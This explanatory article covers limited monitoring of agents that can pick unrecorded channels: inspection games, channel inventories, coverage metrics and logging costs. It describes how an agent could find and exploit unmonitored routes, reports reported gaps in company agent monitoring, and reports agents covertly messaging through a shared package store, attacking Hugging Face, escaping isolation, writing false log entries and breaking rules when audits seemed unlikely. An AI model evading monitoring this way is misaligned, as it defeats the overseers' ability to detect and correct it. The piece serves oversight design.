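# Limited monitoring of an agent that can choose unrecorded channels

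## Recording, coverage and an agent who can choose its channel

Limited monitoring is oversight by someone who cannot watch everything. Tax authorities, ticket inspectors and arms-control inspectors have long worked this way, and companies that run AI agents now do too. Records cost money to keep and more to read, so somebody has to decide which activities to record. That decision is harder when the people, firms or programs being monitored can react to it, because anyone who wants to hide an action may take it where nobody is recording.

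Suppose a company lets an AI agent send information to outsiders by four routes: e-mail, a chat service, file uploads and a tool that runs scripts. The company has the resources to record and check only two, and it always chooses e-mail and chat. The agent takes 400 actions a month, 100 on each route, and eight of them break the company's rules. If those eight are spread at random among the 400, the company can expect to record four of them. If the agent knows which routes are recorded and commits all eight violations on the other two, the company records none. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that it records half the channels and half the actions.

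The company could also fix this without spending more, by choosing a new pair of routes to record at random every morning. Each route belongs to three of the six possible pairs, so it has a one-in-two chance of being recorded that day. If the agent has to act without knowing which pair was chosen, the company can again expect to record half the violations, whichever routes the agent uses.

### The terms

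The overseer is whoever decides what to record and what to read. Game theorists tend to call this party the "inspector" or "defender", and accountants tend to say "auditor". The agent is the party whose actions may be recorded and who may prefer that some are not. It can be an employee, a firm, an intruder or an AI system. A channel is a route by which the agent can act. Theodoro (2026) applies these ideas to software in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, where an action is a tool call that changes the state of the agent's environment or sends data out of it. Making such calls directly is one channel, and making them through a batch tool that runs a whole script of operations at once is another. Outside software, a channel can be a door, a border crossing or a night shift.

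Recording means keeping a trace of an action, whether or not anybody looks at it. Review means examining the trace to judge the action, which a person or a program can do. For example, a company may record every e-mail but review only one in a thousand.

Coverage is the share of actions that the overseer records, so a coverage figure means little without knowing what was counted as an action. Theodoro gave an AI agent queues of office tickets and a batch tool, and the agent put 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through that tool. The agent's own trace and the gateway log each held one entry per script, and the experiment's terms ruled out parsing the script's text. No log therefore itemised the batch channel, meaning that none held an entry for each action. An auditor counting channels would have found only one gap, even though most of the agent's actions fell within it. The agent was not hiding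 actions on instruction, since Theodoro introduced a prompt asking it to undercount them only in a later study.

Displacement is the movement of an activity from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that research has consistently found displacement of crime to be the exception, and that when some crime does move, the amount tends to be smaller than the gains from policing. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI agents, because an agent with two tools that do the same job gives up very little by switching, while a burglar who moves across town may have to give up familiar ground.

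In learning theory, "partial monitoring" means something different from limited monitoring of an agent. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a problem in which a learner sees only a feedback symbol, not the outcome or its own loss.

### Gain, penalty and the chance of detection

Four letters are enough for most of the arithmetic. The agent gets a gain *g* from a violation and loses a penalty *P* if the overseer detects it. (If detection also strips the agent of the gain, *P* includes that loss.) The recording rate *y* is the probability that the overseer records and reviews an action on a given channel. The detection probability *d* is the chance that the overseer recognises a violation on reviewing its record; where no value appears, *d* is 1. The overseer therefore detects a violation with probability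 *yd*, and on average the violation is worth this much to the agent:

*g* − *ydP*

When the result is above zero, violation pays.

In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. Here *y* is 8/20, or 0.4, so the chance of catching a given fault in one audit is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Over three yearly audits the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³ ≈ 0.686, but only if the auditor picks the eight controls afresh each year. An auditor who inspects the same eight every year will never catch a fault in the other twelve.

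Since a 1968 paper by Gary Becker, economists have modelled crime as a choice that weighs gain against probable penalty. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same calculation to the training of language models. They say a model has an incentive towards some behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, even if the model never thinks about rewards.

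### What the agent knows

The company in the earlier example draws two of its four routes each morning. The draw is the actual selection, such as e-mail and uploads on Tuesday, and each route has a one-half probability of being selected. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction between a draw and the probabilities behind it. A security game is a model in which a defender has too few guards for the targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. Software built on such games has helped to place checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights. Korzhyk and colleagues write the draw as a row of ones and zeros, one digit per target. A defender who plays (1, 1, 0) half the time and (0, 1, 1) the other half covers the three targets with probabilities 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

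An agent that sees which channels have been drawn for recording can avoid them, provided an unrecorded channel exists and serves its purpose. Most security-game models assume that the attacker cannot see the current draw. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) question this assumption using a case close to the company's, with four targets and two guards. The defender does worse as soon as the attacker can see whether one particular target has a guard. In *Patrol Security Game*, Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024) model three attackers who all know the patrol strategy but differ in what they can see. One always knows where the patroller is, another waits at one site and strikes when the patroller leaves it, and the third never sees the patroller.

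If the agent knows the recording probabilities but not the draw, and a violation is worth the same on every channel, its best choice is the channel with the lowest *y*. When the probability is one-half everywhere, no channel is better than another. Suppose instead that the company records e-mail and chat with probability 0.8 each, and uploads and scripts with probability 0.2 each. It still records two channels a day, but the agent can now use uploads or scripts and face a recording probability of 0.2.

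Many agents start out knowing neither the draw nor the probabilities, and have to infer what they can from experience. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes the field's usual assumption that attackers watch a site before they strike, and so learn how often each target is guarded but not where the guards will be on the day of the attack. It also acknowledges that many attackers do little watching, and that some could not learn much from it, for instance where the police wear plain clothes.

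How fast an agent learns which channels are recorded depends on whether recording has consequences it can notice. If every recorded violation brings a reprimand, and each violation on a channel has a one-half chance of being recorded, ten in a row would pass without a reprimand only about once in a thousand times. Ten violations without a reprimand are therefore strong evidence that nobody is recording that channel. An overseer who never changes which channels are recorded should not count on keeping the selection secret.

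An agent can also learn from other people's experience. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models a large population of people who copy those who seem to be doing better instead of working out the odds. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses games in which the channels are periods of time and the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side counts the inspections, and once the inspector has used the last one, every remaining period is safe for a violation.

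### Whether the agent cares

Knowledge of the coverage matters only if the agent would act on it. An indifferent agent picks its channels for reasons unrelated to recording, such as speed or habit. An opportunistic agent will use a gap it happens to find but does not look for one. An adversarial agent studies the coverage and plans around it. *Understanding Police Force Resource Allocation using Adversarial Optimal Transport with Incomplete Information* (2024) makes a similar distinction between opportunistic offenders and organised ones who learn the patrol plan by methodical investigation.

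AI systems fall on both sides of these lines. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. In one version, the instructions included a state rule requiring purchases over $1,000 to come from certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. This saving is *g*, although it would go to the company rather than the model. In some trials, the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. A calculating agent should then break the rule, since any *y* below 1 makes the expected fine smaller than the saving.

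Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like such an agent. It complied in 34% of trials when the fine was small and unlikely, and in 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Three other models complied at least 90% of the time at every level of enforcement, as long as the instructions phrased the rule as a command. But Gemini also complied in every trial that mentioned no fine. The expression *g* − *ydP* cannot explain this, because it makes violation most attractive when there is no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues think that naming a fine turns a prohibition into a price.

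The models also responded to news about other companies. Under weak enforcement, hearing that another company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. Hearing that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but reliably in only two of the twelve models. The models seem to have learned from other companies' experience. In 96% of all violations they openly mentioned the rule they were breaking, which suggests they were not acting as adversaries.

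Weaker evidence comes from *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), in which Covas and Hidalgo Toledo staged debates between copies of GPT-5.2. The variety of the debaters' vocabulary rose by about 24 or 25% over a session when their instructions described people monitoring them, and by about 18% when the instructions described an audience of researchers who were not monitoring. This was a change in style, and the debaters had no rule to break, so the result is little more than a reason not to assume that an agent is indifferent to monitoring.

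### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and commitment

The agent and the overseer each have a best move that depends on what the other does. An inspection game models this situation, and the smallest one has a single channel and a single decision for each side. The table lists the agent's payoff first and the overseer's second. The agent's payoffs are those of the simplest game in Kolokoltsov and colleagues, with *g* = 2 and *P* = 3. The overseer's payoffs differ from those of their inspector, who gains overall by catching a violator, because most overseers would prefer that no violation had occurred. Recording lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, a detected violation lowers it by a further 1, and an undetected violation lowers it by 4.

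| | Overseer records | Overseer does not record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −1, −2 | 2, −4 |
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every cell, one side does better by switching. If the agent complies, the overseer loses 1 less by not recording. If the overseer is not recording, the agent gains 2 by violating. The overseer then prefers to record, because it loses 2 instead of 4, and the agent responds by complying, which returns them to the first cell.

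The solution is to choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each possible move, as the company's morning draw does. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. This game has exactly one, in which the overseer records with probability 2/3, the agent violates with probability 1/3, and the overseer loses 4/3 on average. Real agents may not reach the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues find a mixed equilibrium of this type between a model that answers questions and a second model that audits the answers, but they note that the models do not in general converge to it as they learn.

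The overseer can do better by committing in advance to a recording probability that the agent believes it will carry out. If that probability is just above two-thirds, violating leaves the agent slightly worse off on average, so an agent that weighs gain against penalty always complies. The overseer's only loss then comes from recording, and is about 2/3, half its loss at equilibrium. Von Stengel proves a similar result for a sequence of inspections, in which the inspector commits to the equilibrium probabilities and the other side obeys as long as any inspections remain.

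The overseer's promise is hard to keep because, once the agent complies, every recording looks like a waste of money. An agent that expects the overseer to skip recordings as a result has no reason to comply. Von Stengel's solution is a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. Reputation is the more common solution. A defender who keeps to the same probabilities for long enough becomes known for them, but this works only if the attacker has been watching over time, as *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out.

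The overseer often does not need to know whether the agent has been observing its monitoring. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, the best probabilities to commit to are also equilibrium probabilities against an attacker who has observed nothing. The proof assumes that the attacker strikes only one target. The result can fail if the attacker strikes several at once, and an agent with four open channels may well use two of them on the same day.

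## Listing the channels and measuring what share is recorded

An overseer has to find the channels before deciding how often to record them. The company that draws two of its four routes each morning can draw only from the routes it has listed. If the agent had a fifth, unlisted route, the draw would never select it. The recording rate *y* there would be zero, and the agent would keep the whole gain from any violation.

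*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes the difficulty as a mismatch between what a system can do, which depends on its engineering, and what its rules and monitors cover, which depends on policy. Different teams usually maintain the two and change them at different times, so they stop matching. Some of the system's abilities then fall under no rule, and some rules apply to abilities it does not have. Those unused rules can inflate a coverage figure. For example, recording a fax line that a company's agent cannot use adds to the count of recorded channels without capturing any more of the agent's actions.

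### Building the inventory

The overseer starts by listing the processes that can begin an action. Besides the agent itself, these may include helper agents it starts (subagents), scheduled jobs, test runs, training runs and scripts that keep running after the agent has finished.

Subagents are easy to leave out of a list of channels. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finished three weeks of testing part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its internal agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that the monitoring missed subagent calls entirely and did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each gap was a whole class of traffic, so reading a larger sample of the traffic already listed would not have closed either one. Anthropic fixed the subagent fault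 within a day of learning about it. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had patched some of the flaws, and judged that none severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's risk report on its Opus 4.6 model.

The overseer next lists the routes that each process can take. Credentials, permissions and network rules are better starting points than tool descriptions, because they determine what a process can reach, whatever its designers intended. A tool's description explains what the tool is for, but the overseer needs to know what it can carry. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another but could install software from a shared package store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had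 used that store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of the agents' messaging tools would not have included the package store.

The list also goes out of date. McCann points out that an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody anticipated, so one new tool may add several new channels. The overseer should review the list again whenever someone adds a tool or widens a permission.

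Some routes are better closed than recorded. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments in which the company now trains and tests its models. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments, and the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The inventory should therefore still list closed routes, with the date each closure was last tested.

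For each open route, the overseer then identifies where the record comes from. It may come from the agent's own trace, a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, or the receiving system, such as a mail server. These sources can differ in how much detail they record. For example, a gateway may log a script as one request, while the file server logs each file the script changes.

Finally, the overseer needs to know who controls that component. If the agent can edit the log or switch it off, the record is only as reliable as the agent. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) grade the protection of records on four levels in *Auditable Agents*. At level 0, someone can alter an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links entries with mathematical fingerprints, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which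 let an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it.

Even the highest level only protects entries after they are written, and does not ensure that they are true. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an overseer counting entries would have counted the false entries as recorded actions. In October 2026 METR recommended treating observability tools, the software that records and displays what a system does, as security-critical infrastructure.

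For the company with four routes, the finished inventory might look like this.

| Route | Processes that can use it | What writes the record | Who controls the writer | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | Agent, subagents | Mail server | Mail team | One entry per message, with text |
| Chat | Agent, scheduled jobs | Chat provider | Outside firm | One entry per message, with text |
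| Uploads | Agent, subagents | Gateway | Security team | One entry per file, without contents |
| Scripts | Agent, subagents, scheduled jobs | Agent's own trace | Agent can edit it | One entry per script |

Monitoring of scripts needs the most work because three types of process can use them, the log does not itemise what the scripts do, and the agent can change the log. Monitoring of uploads needs less work, although a reviewer could only count the files, not check their contents.

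The company should test the table before relying on it. To do this, the company can send a harmless, marked action down each route from each process and check whether a record arrives. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could do a similar check by running agent traffic through a company's live monitoring to see whether the monitors receive it.

Another test, used by Shi and DiFranzo (2026) in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, follows a single action from the permission that allowed it, through the record it left and any point at which someone could have stopped it, to independent checking, repair and complaint. They looked for these stages in 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but a validator independent of the agent was clearly visible in only 4. The sample favours detailed documents and excludes controls that companies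 keep private. Still, outsiders reading such documents will often learn that a log exists but seldom whether anyone independent checks the agent's work.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Once the list is complete, the overseer can calculate coverage, which depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions in a month. Most are edits to test copies of software, where a mistake does almost no damage. Others edit documents that the staff share, and a few change the live systems that customers use. The company records everything except the changes to live systems. The table shows the company's estimate of the damage one bad action of each type could do.

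| Activity | Actions | Recorded | Damage from one bad action | Possible damage in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing test copies | 950,000 | All | $1 | $950,000 |
| Changing shared documents | 49,000 | All | $50 | $2,450,000 |
| Changing live systems | 1,000 | None | $10,000 | $10,000,000 |

The share of actions the company records depends on how it measures them. It records 999,000 of its million actions, or 99.9%. If it counts only consequential actions, meaning those that change something outside the test copies, it records 49,000 of 50,000, or 98%. If it weights each action by the damage it could do, the recorded actions account for $3.4 million of the $13.4 million in potential damage, or about 25%.

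More generally, let *u* be the share of actions that the company does not record, and suppose that an unrecorded action could on average do *k* times as much damage as a recorded one. The unrecorded share of possible damage is then:

*uk* / (*uk* + 1 − *u*)

When *u* is 0.001, this exceeds one-half once *k* is greater than 999. A ratio that large is plausible when some actions touch a scratch file and others touch a customer database. In the example, *k* is about 2,900.

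The weakness of the damage-weighted figure is that it relies on a guess about damage. Here the conclusion holds even if the guess is fairly bad. Recorded activity would make up half the total only if the company were overstating the danger to live systems about threefold.

The recorded share of consequential actions is easier to agree on, because each type of action only has to be classed as consequential or not. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors measure this kind of coverage. Their examples of consequential traffic include subagent calls, test runs, and activity that involves sensitive data, live systems or the files that hold a trained model. But the result depends heavily on which actions the company counts as consequential. If it had counted only actions that could affect customers, its coverage would have been zero instead of 98%.

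The damage-weighted figure also treats every action as equally likely to go wrong. That assumption may be good enough for accidents, but an agent that intends to do damage and knows what the company records will choose the live systems. With such an agent, the overseer learns more from a list of the unrecorded channels and the worst that could happen on each than from any percentage.

A coverage figure should include its unit, such as sessions, requests or individual actions, because a script that performs 50 operations may count as one request to a gateway but 50 actions on the systems it changes. In Theodoro's experiment, counting log entries would have given the batch tool far too little weight.

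### Recorded actions and reconstructable ones

A log can have an entry for every action and still be of little use to a reviewer. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a database. The log records that the call happened, but not what the agent asked for or what the database returned.

Two proposed measures are meant to distinguish a good log from a poor one. Action Coverage Rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Policy-relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and task handoffs to other agents. Record Fidelity is the share of required fields that a reviewer can recover for each recorded action.

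Suppose an agent makes 200 database calls in a month and the log records 190 of them. Its Action Coverage Rate is 95%, though the company needs a source other than the log to know about the missing ten. To decide whether a call disclosed customer data, a reviewer needs five fields: the time, the process that made the call, the name of the database, the query and the data returned. The log holds only the first three, so Record Fidelity is 60%, and the reviewer cannot decide this for any of the 190 logged calls.

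Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, no matter how many entries there are. A company whose database log omits the query will benefit more from adding that field than from finding the ten missing calls.

A log in which 114 of the 190 entries have all five fields and the other 76 have none would also average 60%, and the reviewer could settle 114 cases with it. A company that reports the two measures should therefore also report the share of actions with complete entries.

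Complete entries can still mislead a reviewer if the log omits the steps between them. In another example from *Auditable Agents*, an agent reads customer records and then sends an e-mail. The log includes both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt and that a person approved a reworded version. Without those steps, a reviewer cannot tell an ordinary e-mail from an attempt to get round the check.

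### Coverage at OpenAI

In its account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, OpenAI reported that its monitoring leaves out less than 0.1% of traffic. Charnock and colleagues cite this figure alongside the attack on Hugging Face, which began in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on those tests, and OpenAI's monitoring did not identify the attack. Coverage of coding agents can be almost total while a different activity goes unmonitored, and an outsider who knew only the 0.1% figure would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

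An outside estimate became available in October. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work at OpenAI, beginning on 21 July. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers, and tried to estimate what fraction of the agents' activity the company monitored.

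*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, an interface for other programs, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. If the two carried equal amounts of traffic, the combined eligible share would be between 87% and 97%, and that figure would not show which had the larger gap.

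Even by the Codex estimate, the share left out is at least eight times OpenAI's figure of 0.1%. The two figures may refer to different months or count different things, so this does not show that OpenAI's was wrong when the company published it. An action can also be eligible for review without being reviewed. Companies tend to run cheap monitors on most traffic and expensive ones on what looks risky, so two actions counted as covered can have quite different chances of being detected.

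Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and test runs in which sufficiently capable models use tools, the type of activity that its reasoning monitors had missed in July. It is less clear whether OpenAI's practice meets these requirements. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the exercise did not establish the expanded system's coverage. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

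The July incident also shows the difference between recording and review. The reasoning monitors were not running, so *y* was zero for them, but OpenAI was keeping transcripts of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues later reconstructed much of the attack from about 1,300 of these transcripts. People could use the transcripts to explain the attack afterwards, but unread transcripts could not help anyone stop it.

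The transcripts were also incomplete. Charnock and colleagues estimate that around 10% of agent activity was missing, and attribute this to runs that ended early and to resets of the containers, the sealed environments in which the agents ran. The original investigation made a narrower estimate, which covered activity on the message board. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most of the transcripts lacked a little of their agent's work, so the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity.

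Counting agents would therefore have made the data look more complete than counting actions did. The 90% also covers only activity on the message board, not everything the agents did during the test. With a random sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

### Whether a 1% gap compounds

McCann argues that even very high coverage fails when agents take many actions. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the pathways through which an agent can act. The chance that at least one of *n* independent actions falls outside it is:

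1 − 0.99*ⁿ*

If each action independently has a 1% chance of going unrecorded, the chance that at least one goes unrecorded is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions in one task, so McCann calls 99% coverage structurally inadequate for them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% is a share of pathways, and the formula takes a share of actions. The two are equal only if the agent spreads its actions evenly over its pathways. An agent with 100 pathways, one of them unrecorded, might do all its ordinary work on ten of the recorded pathways. It could then take a million actions without using the unrecorded one.

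The formula also assumes that each action goes unrecorded at random, independently of the others. The gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI were whole classes of traffic or stretches of a transcript. If a company loses 1% of its runs entirely and records the rest in full, a run of 100 actions has a 1% chance of containing an unrecorded action, not 63%. But when a run is lost, all 100 actions are missing. The average loss is one action per run either way, but an investigator would much rather lose one action from each of 100 runs than lose one whole run.

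Most unrecorded actions are harmless. Suppose that one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that violations are no more common among unrecorded actions than among recorded ones. The chance that a run of 100 actions contains an unrecorded violation is then about 0.1%. An overseer who mistakes the 63% figure for the chance of a missed violation overestimates that chance by a factor of more than 600.

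For an agent that chooses its channel, the formula errs in the opposite direction and gives too low a chance of a miss. Such an agent needs only one action, and the company is certain to miss it if the agent uses the unrecorded pathway. Better coverage may make no difference. Recording 99.9% of pathways instead of 99% cuts the formula's answer for 100 actions from 63% to about 10%, but the agent can still use any unrecorded pathway that suits its purpose.

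The formula fits an opportunistic agent best. The longer such an agent works, the more likely it is to find an unrecorded channel, and if it tries channels more or less at random, that likelihood grows roughly as McCann calculates. A company with such agents has a reason to check its longest-running tasks for unrecorded channels first.

McCann concludes that companies should stop relying on a separate monitor and instead build agents so that every action passes through a single boundary, which can refuse the action and records it as it carries it out. The strongest reason to do this is that an agent may look for gaps in the monitoring, and the 63% figure does not apply to such an agent. The change is expensive because, as McCann acknowledges, most existing agent frameworks let programs act on the outside world directly and would need rebuilding. A company that cannot afford to rebuild has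 to pay to record each channel separately.

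## What recording costs and where to save

Recording a channel slows down the system being recorded and fills up storage. Somebody has to read the log, much of what looks suspicious in it turns out to be harmless, and the log exposes the work of everyone who used the channel. Reading the log usually takes far more resources than writing it, so the largest saving comes from recording almost everything and reviewing only a small random sample, chosen after the agent has acted.

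### Slowdown and lost events

The most detailed logs come from the operating system. Whenever a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network, it makes a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A logger can record each of these requests, known as system calls, but a busy computer makes a great many. In *overhead of auditd*, a message to a mailing list about Linux's standard audit tool, Grubb (2019) warned that auditing every system call of every program "will kill your system". A year earlier, *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking* had traced much of the overhead to redundant events and proposed suppressing them inside the kernel.

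When events arrive faster than a logger can handle them, it has to delay the programs or drop events. *eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, measured both effects with a test that imitates a mail server. The standard tool, auditd, lost nothing but made the test take about eight times as long. The research loggers CamFlow and ProvBPF let the test run but lost about 66% and 98% of events, respectively. The paper's own logger, also called eAudit, encodes events compactly and uses two levels of buffers to absorb bursts. Its overhead was 4.5%, and it lost nothing at loads where the best earlier systems lost over 90%.

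A second group, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), has since tested eAudit in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*. They created 50,000 files, opened 50,000 web connections and started a small program 50,000 times, so they knew how many entries each log should hold. eAudit again lost no entries, and added 5.9% to processor time in the network test and 12% in the file test. Four other systems, which link events into a graph of causes and effects as they record, lost 90 to 100% of entries in most tests. CamFlow added 55% to processor time in the network test and 45% in the file test, yet lost about 95% of the entries in both.

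eAudit keeps up partly because it writes a plain stream of events and builds no graph. An overseer can apply the same principle elsewhere by doing as little as possible at the moment of recording and leaving the analysis for later.

Lost events also make a review rate misleading. If a log has lost 95% of events, an overseer who reviews 1% of its entries is reviewing 0.05% of what happened. Losses are heaviest when the machine is busiest, and Sekar and colleagues add that operators may switch off a slow logger at those times.

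Recording fewer programs reduces the load by an amount that depends on where events are filtered. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and wanted records from only one. In the test that started programs, their most efficient logger added 0.45% to processor time when the system excluded the second container before the logger ran, 0.85% when the logger checked each event itself, and 1.66% when it recorded everything for filtering afterwards. If the second container later comes under suspicion, only the last method will have any record of it, and many overseers would accept 1.2 percentage points more processor time than the first method uses to have that record.

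### Storage

In three minutes of the mail-server test, the loggers that Sekar and colleagues compared each wrote between 9 and 41 gigabytes. If an ordinary machine produces events at a tenth of the test's rate, even the logger with the smallest log would write more than 400 gigabytes a day on it, or about 78 terabytes in six months. eAudit's files are about a tenth the size of the others', so six months of its records would take less space than one month of theirs.

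Recording an AI agent's tool calls produces far less data than recording system calls. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company began logging Cursor, a coding agent that hundreds of its developers use. A 280-line script adds a log entry whenever the agent runs a command, reads or edits a file, or calls another tool. In the two months after the rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day. If an entry takes five kilobytes, each machine produces about one megabyte a day. The log is also less detailed, because a command that starts a long script appears as one command.

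Elastic also had to choose between delaying work and losing records. Its script approves the agent's action first and writes the entry afterwards, so a fault in the script loses a log entry but does not delay a developer. That suits a company whose developers would uninstall a tool that slowed them down. An overseer might prefer to delay a large payment rather than lose the record of it.

Keeping a logger running takes work too. Cursor reads its logging settings only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment system showed success on every machine while no records arrived. The company had to prompt developers to restart Cursor.

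### Review and false alarms

Wijk and colleagues investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of credits over six days for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did much of the reading. They had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Even if all the money had gone on the transcripts, the cost would have been about $300 per transcript.

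OpenAI provided the credits for free. The figure doesn't include the time spent by the three investigators or the nine OpenAI researchers they spoke to in some depth. Charnock and colleagues note that assessments inside a company can slow or displace its other work.

The AI review was unreliable despite the money spent on it. The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The detection probability *d* was therefore below 1 by an unknown amount. Wijk and colleagues nonetheless say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

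False alarms add to the cost because violations are rare. Suppose an automatic monitor screens a million actions a day, of which 100 break a rule. If it flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless actions, it produces 90 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Checking every alarm at $0.50 each costs about $5,000 a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about $545.

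Elastic had the same problem when it searched for agents that had read files containing passwords or keys. Agents read such files constantly because the files also hold connection settings. Elastic therefore compares each machine with its own usual level. If a machine normally has about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour from outside the current project are worth investigating. This removes many false alarms, but a single harmful read will not stand out from the usual four.

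### Privacy

Logging an agent's actions also records what the person using it does. Elastic logs commands, file paths and tool names, but not file contents, developers' prompts or the model's replies. Only a small team has full access. Before the rollout, the company published an internal page explaining what it would collect and who could search it, and it reports no pushback on the idea of logging.

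Leaving prompts out of the log protects developers and saves space, but it limits what a reviewer can conclude. For example, a reviewer can see that an agent opened a file of passwords, but not whether the developer asked it to or whether it was following instructions that an outsider had planted in a web page. An overseer who needs to tell these cases apart could encrypt the prompts and decrypt them only for actions selected for review. Reviewers would then read fewer people's prompts, although anyone who stole both the log and the key could read them all.

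### Recording everything and reviewing a sample

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents take a million actions a day, recording an action costs $0.001, and reviewing one costs $0.50. The table compares three ways to spend money on recording and review.

| Policy | Recording per day | Review per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record all, review all | $1,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
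| Record all, review 1% | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Record 1%, review all of that | $10 | $5,000 | $5,010 |

Reviewing everything costs more than 80 times as much as reviewing 1%. Recording everything, by contrast, adds only $990 a day to the cheapest policy. If *r* is the price of recording an action, *v* the price of reviewing one and *s* the share reviewed, the cost per action is:

*r* + *sv*

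Here *r* is $0.001 and *sv* is $0.005, so recording could become five times as expensive before it cost as much as review.

Under both of the cheaper policies, the company reviews 1% of all actions, so the chance *y* that it both records and reviews a given action is 0.01. Whether that deters an agent depends on the gain and the penalty. The two policies differ in what the company can do after it finds a violation. Suppose 200 of an agent's 30,000 actions in a month are violations. A 1% sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the company kept a full log, it can then review everything the agent did for $15,000. If it recorded only 1% of actions, it will have records of about two violations and cannot recover the others.

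The company must also decide whether to sample single actions or whole sessions. Suppose a session has 100 actions, 20 of which are violations. If the company samples 1% of all actions, it has an 18% chance of reviewing at least one of the 20. If it samples 1% of all sessions, it reviews the same number of actions on average but has only a 1% chance of reviewing this session.

Drawing single actions for review looks much better on these numbers, but a violation can look harmless on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that messages and fragments of the agents' reasoning were hard to interpret without extensive context. A sensible compromise is to draw single actions and let the reviewer open the entries around them. Each review then takes more work, and the surrounding entries must have been recorded, which is another reason to record everything.

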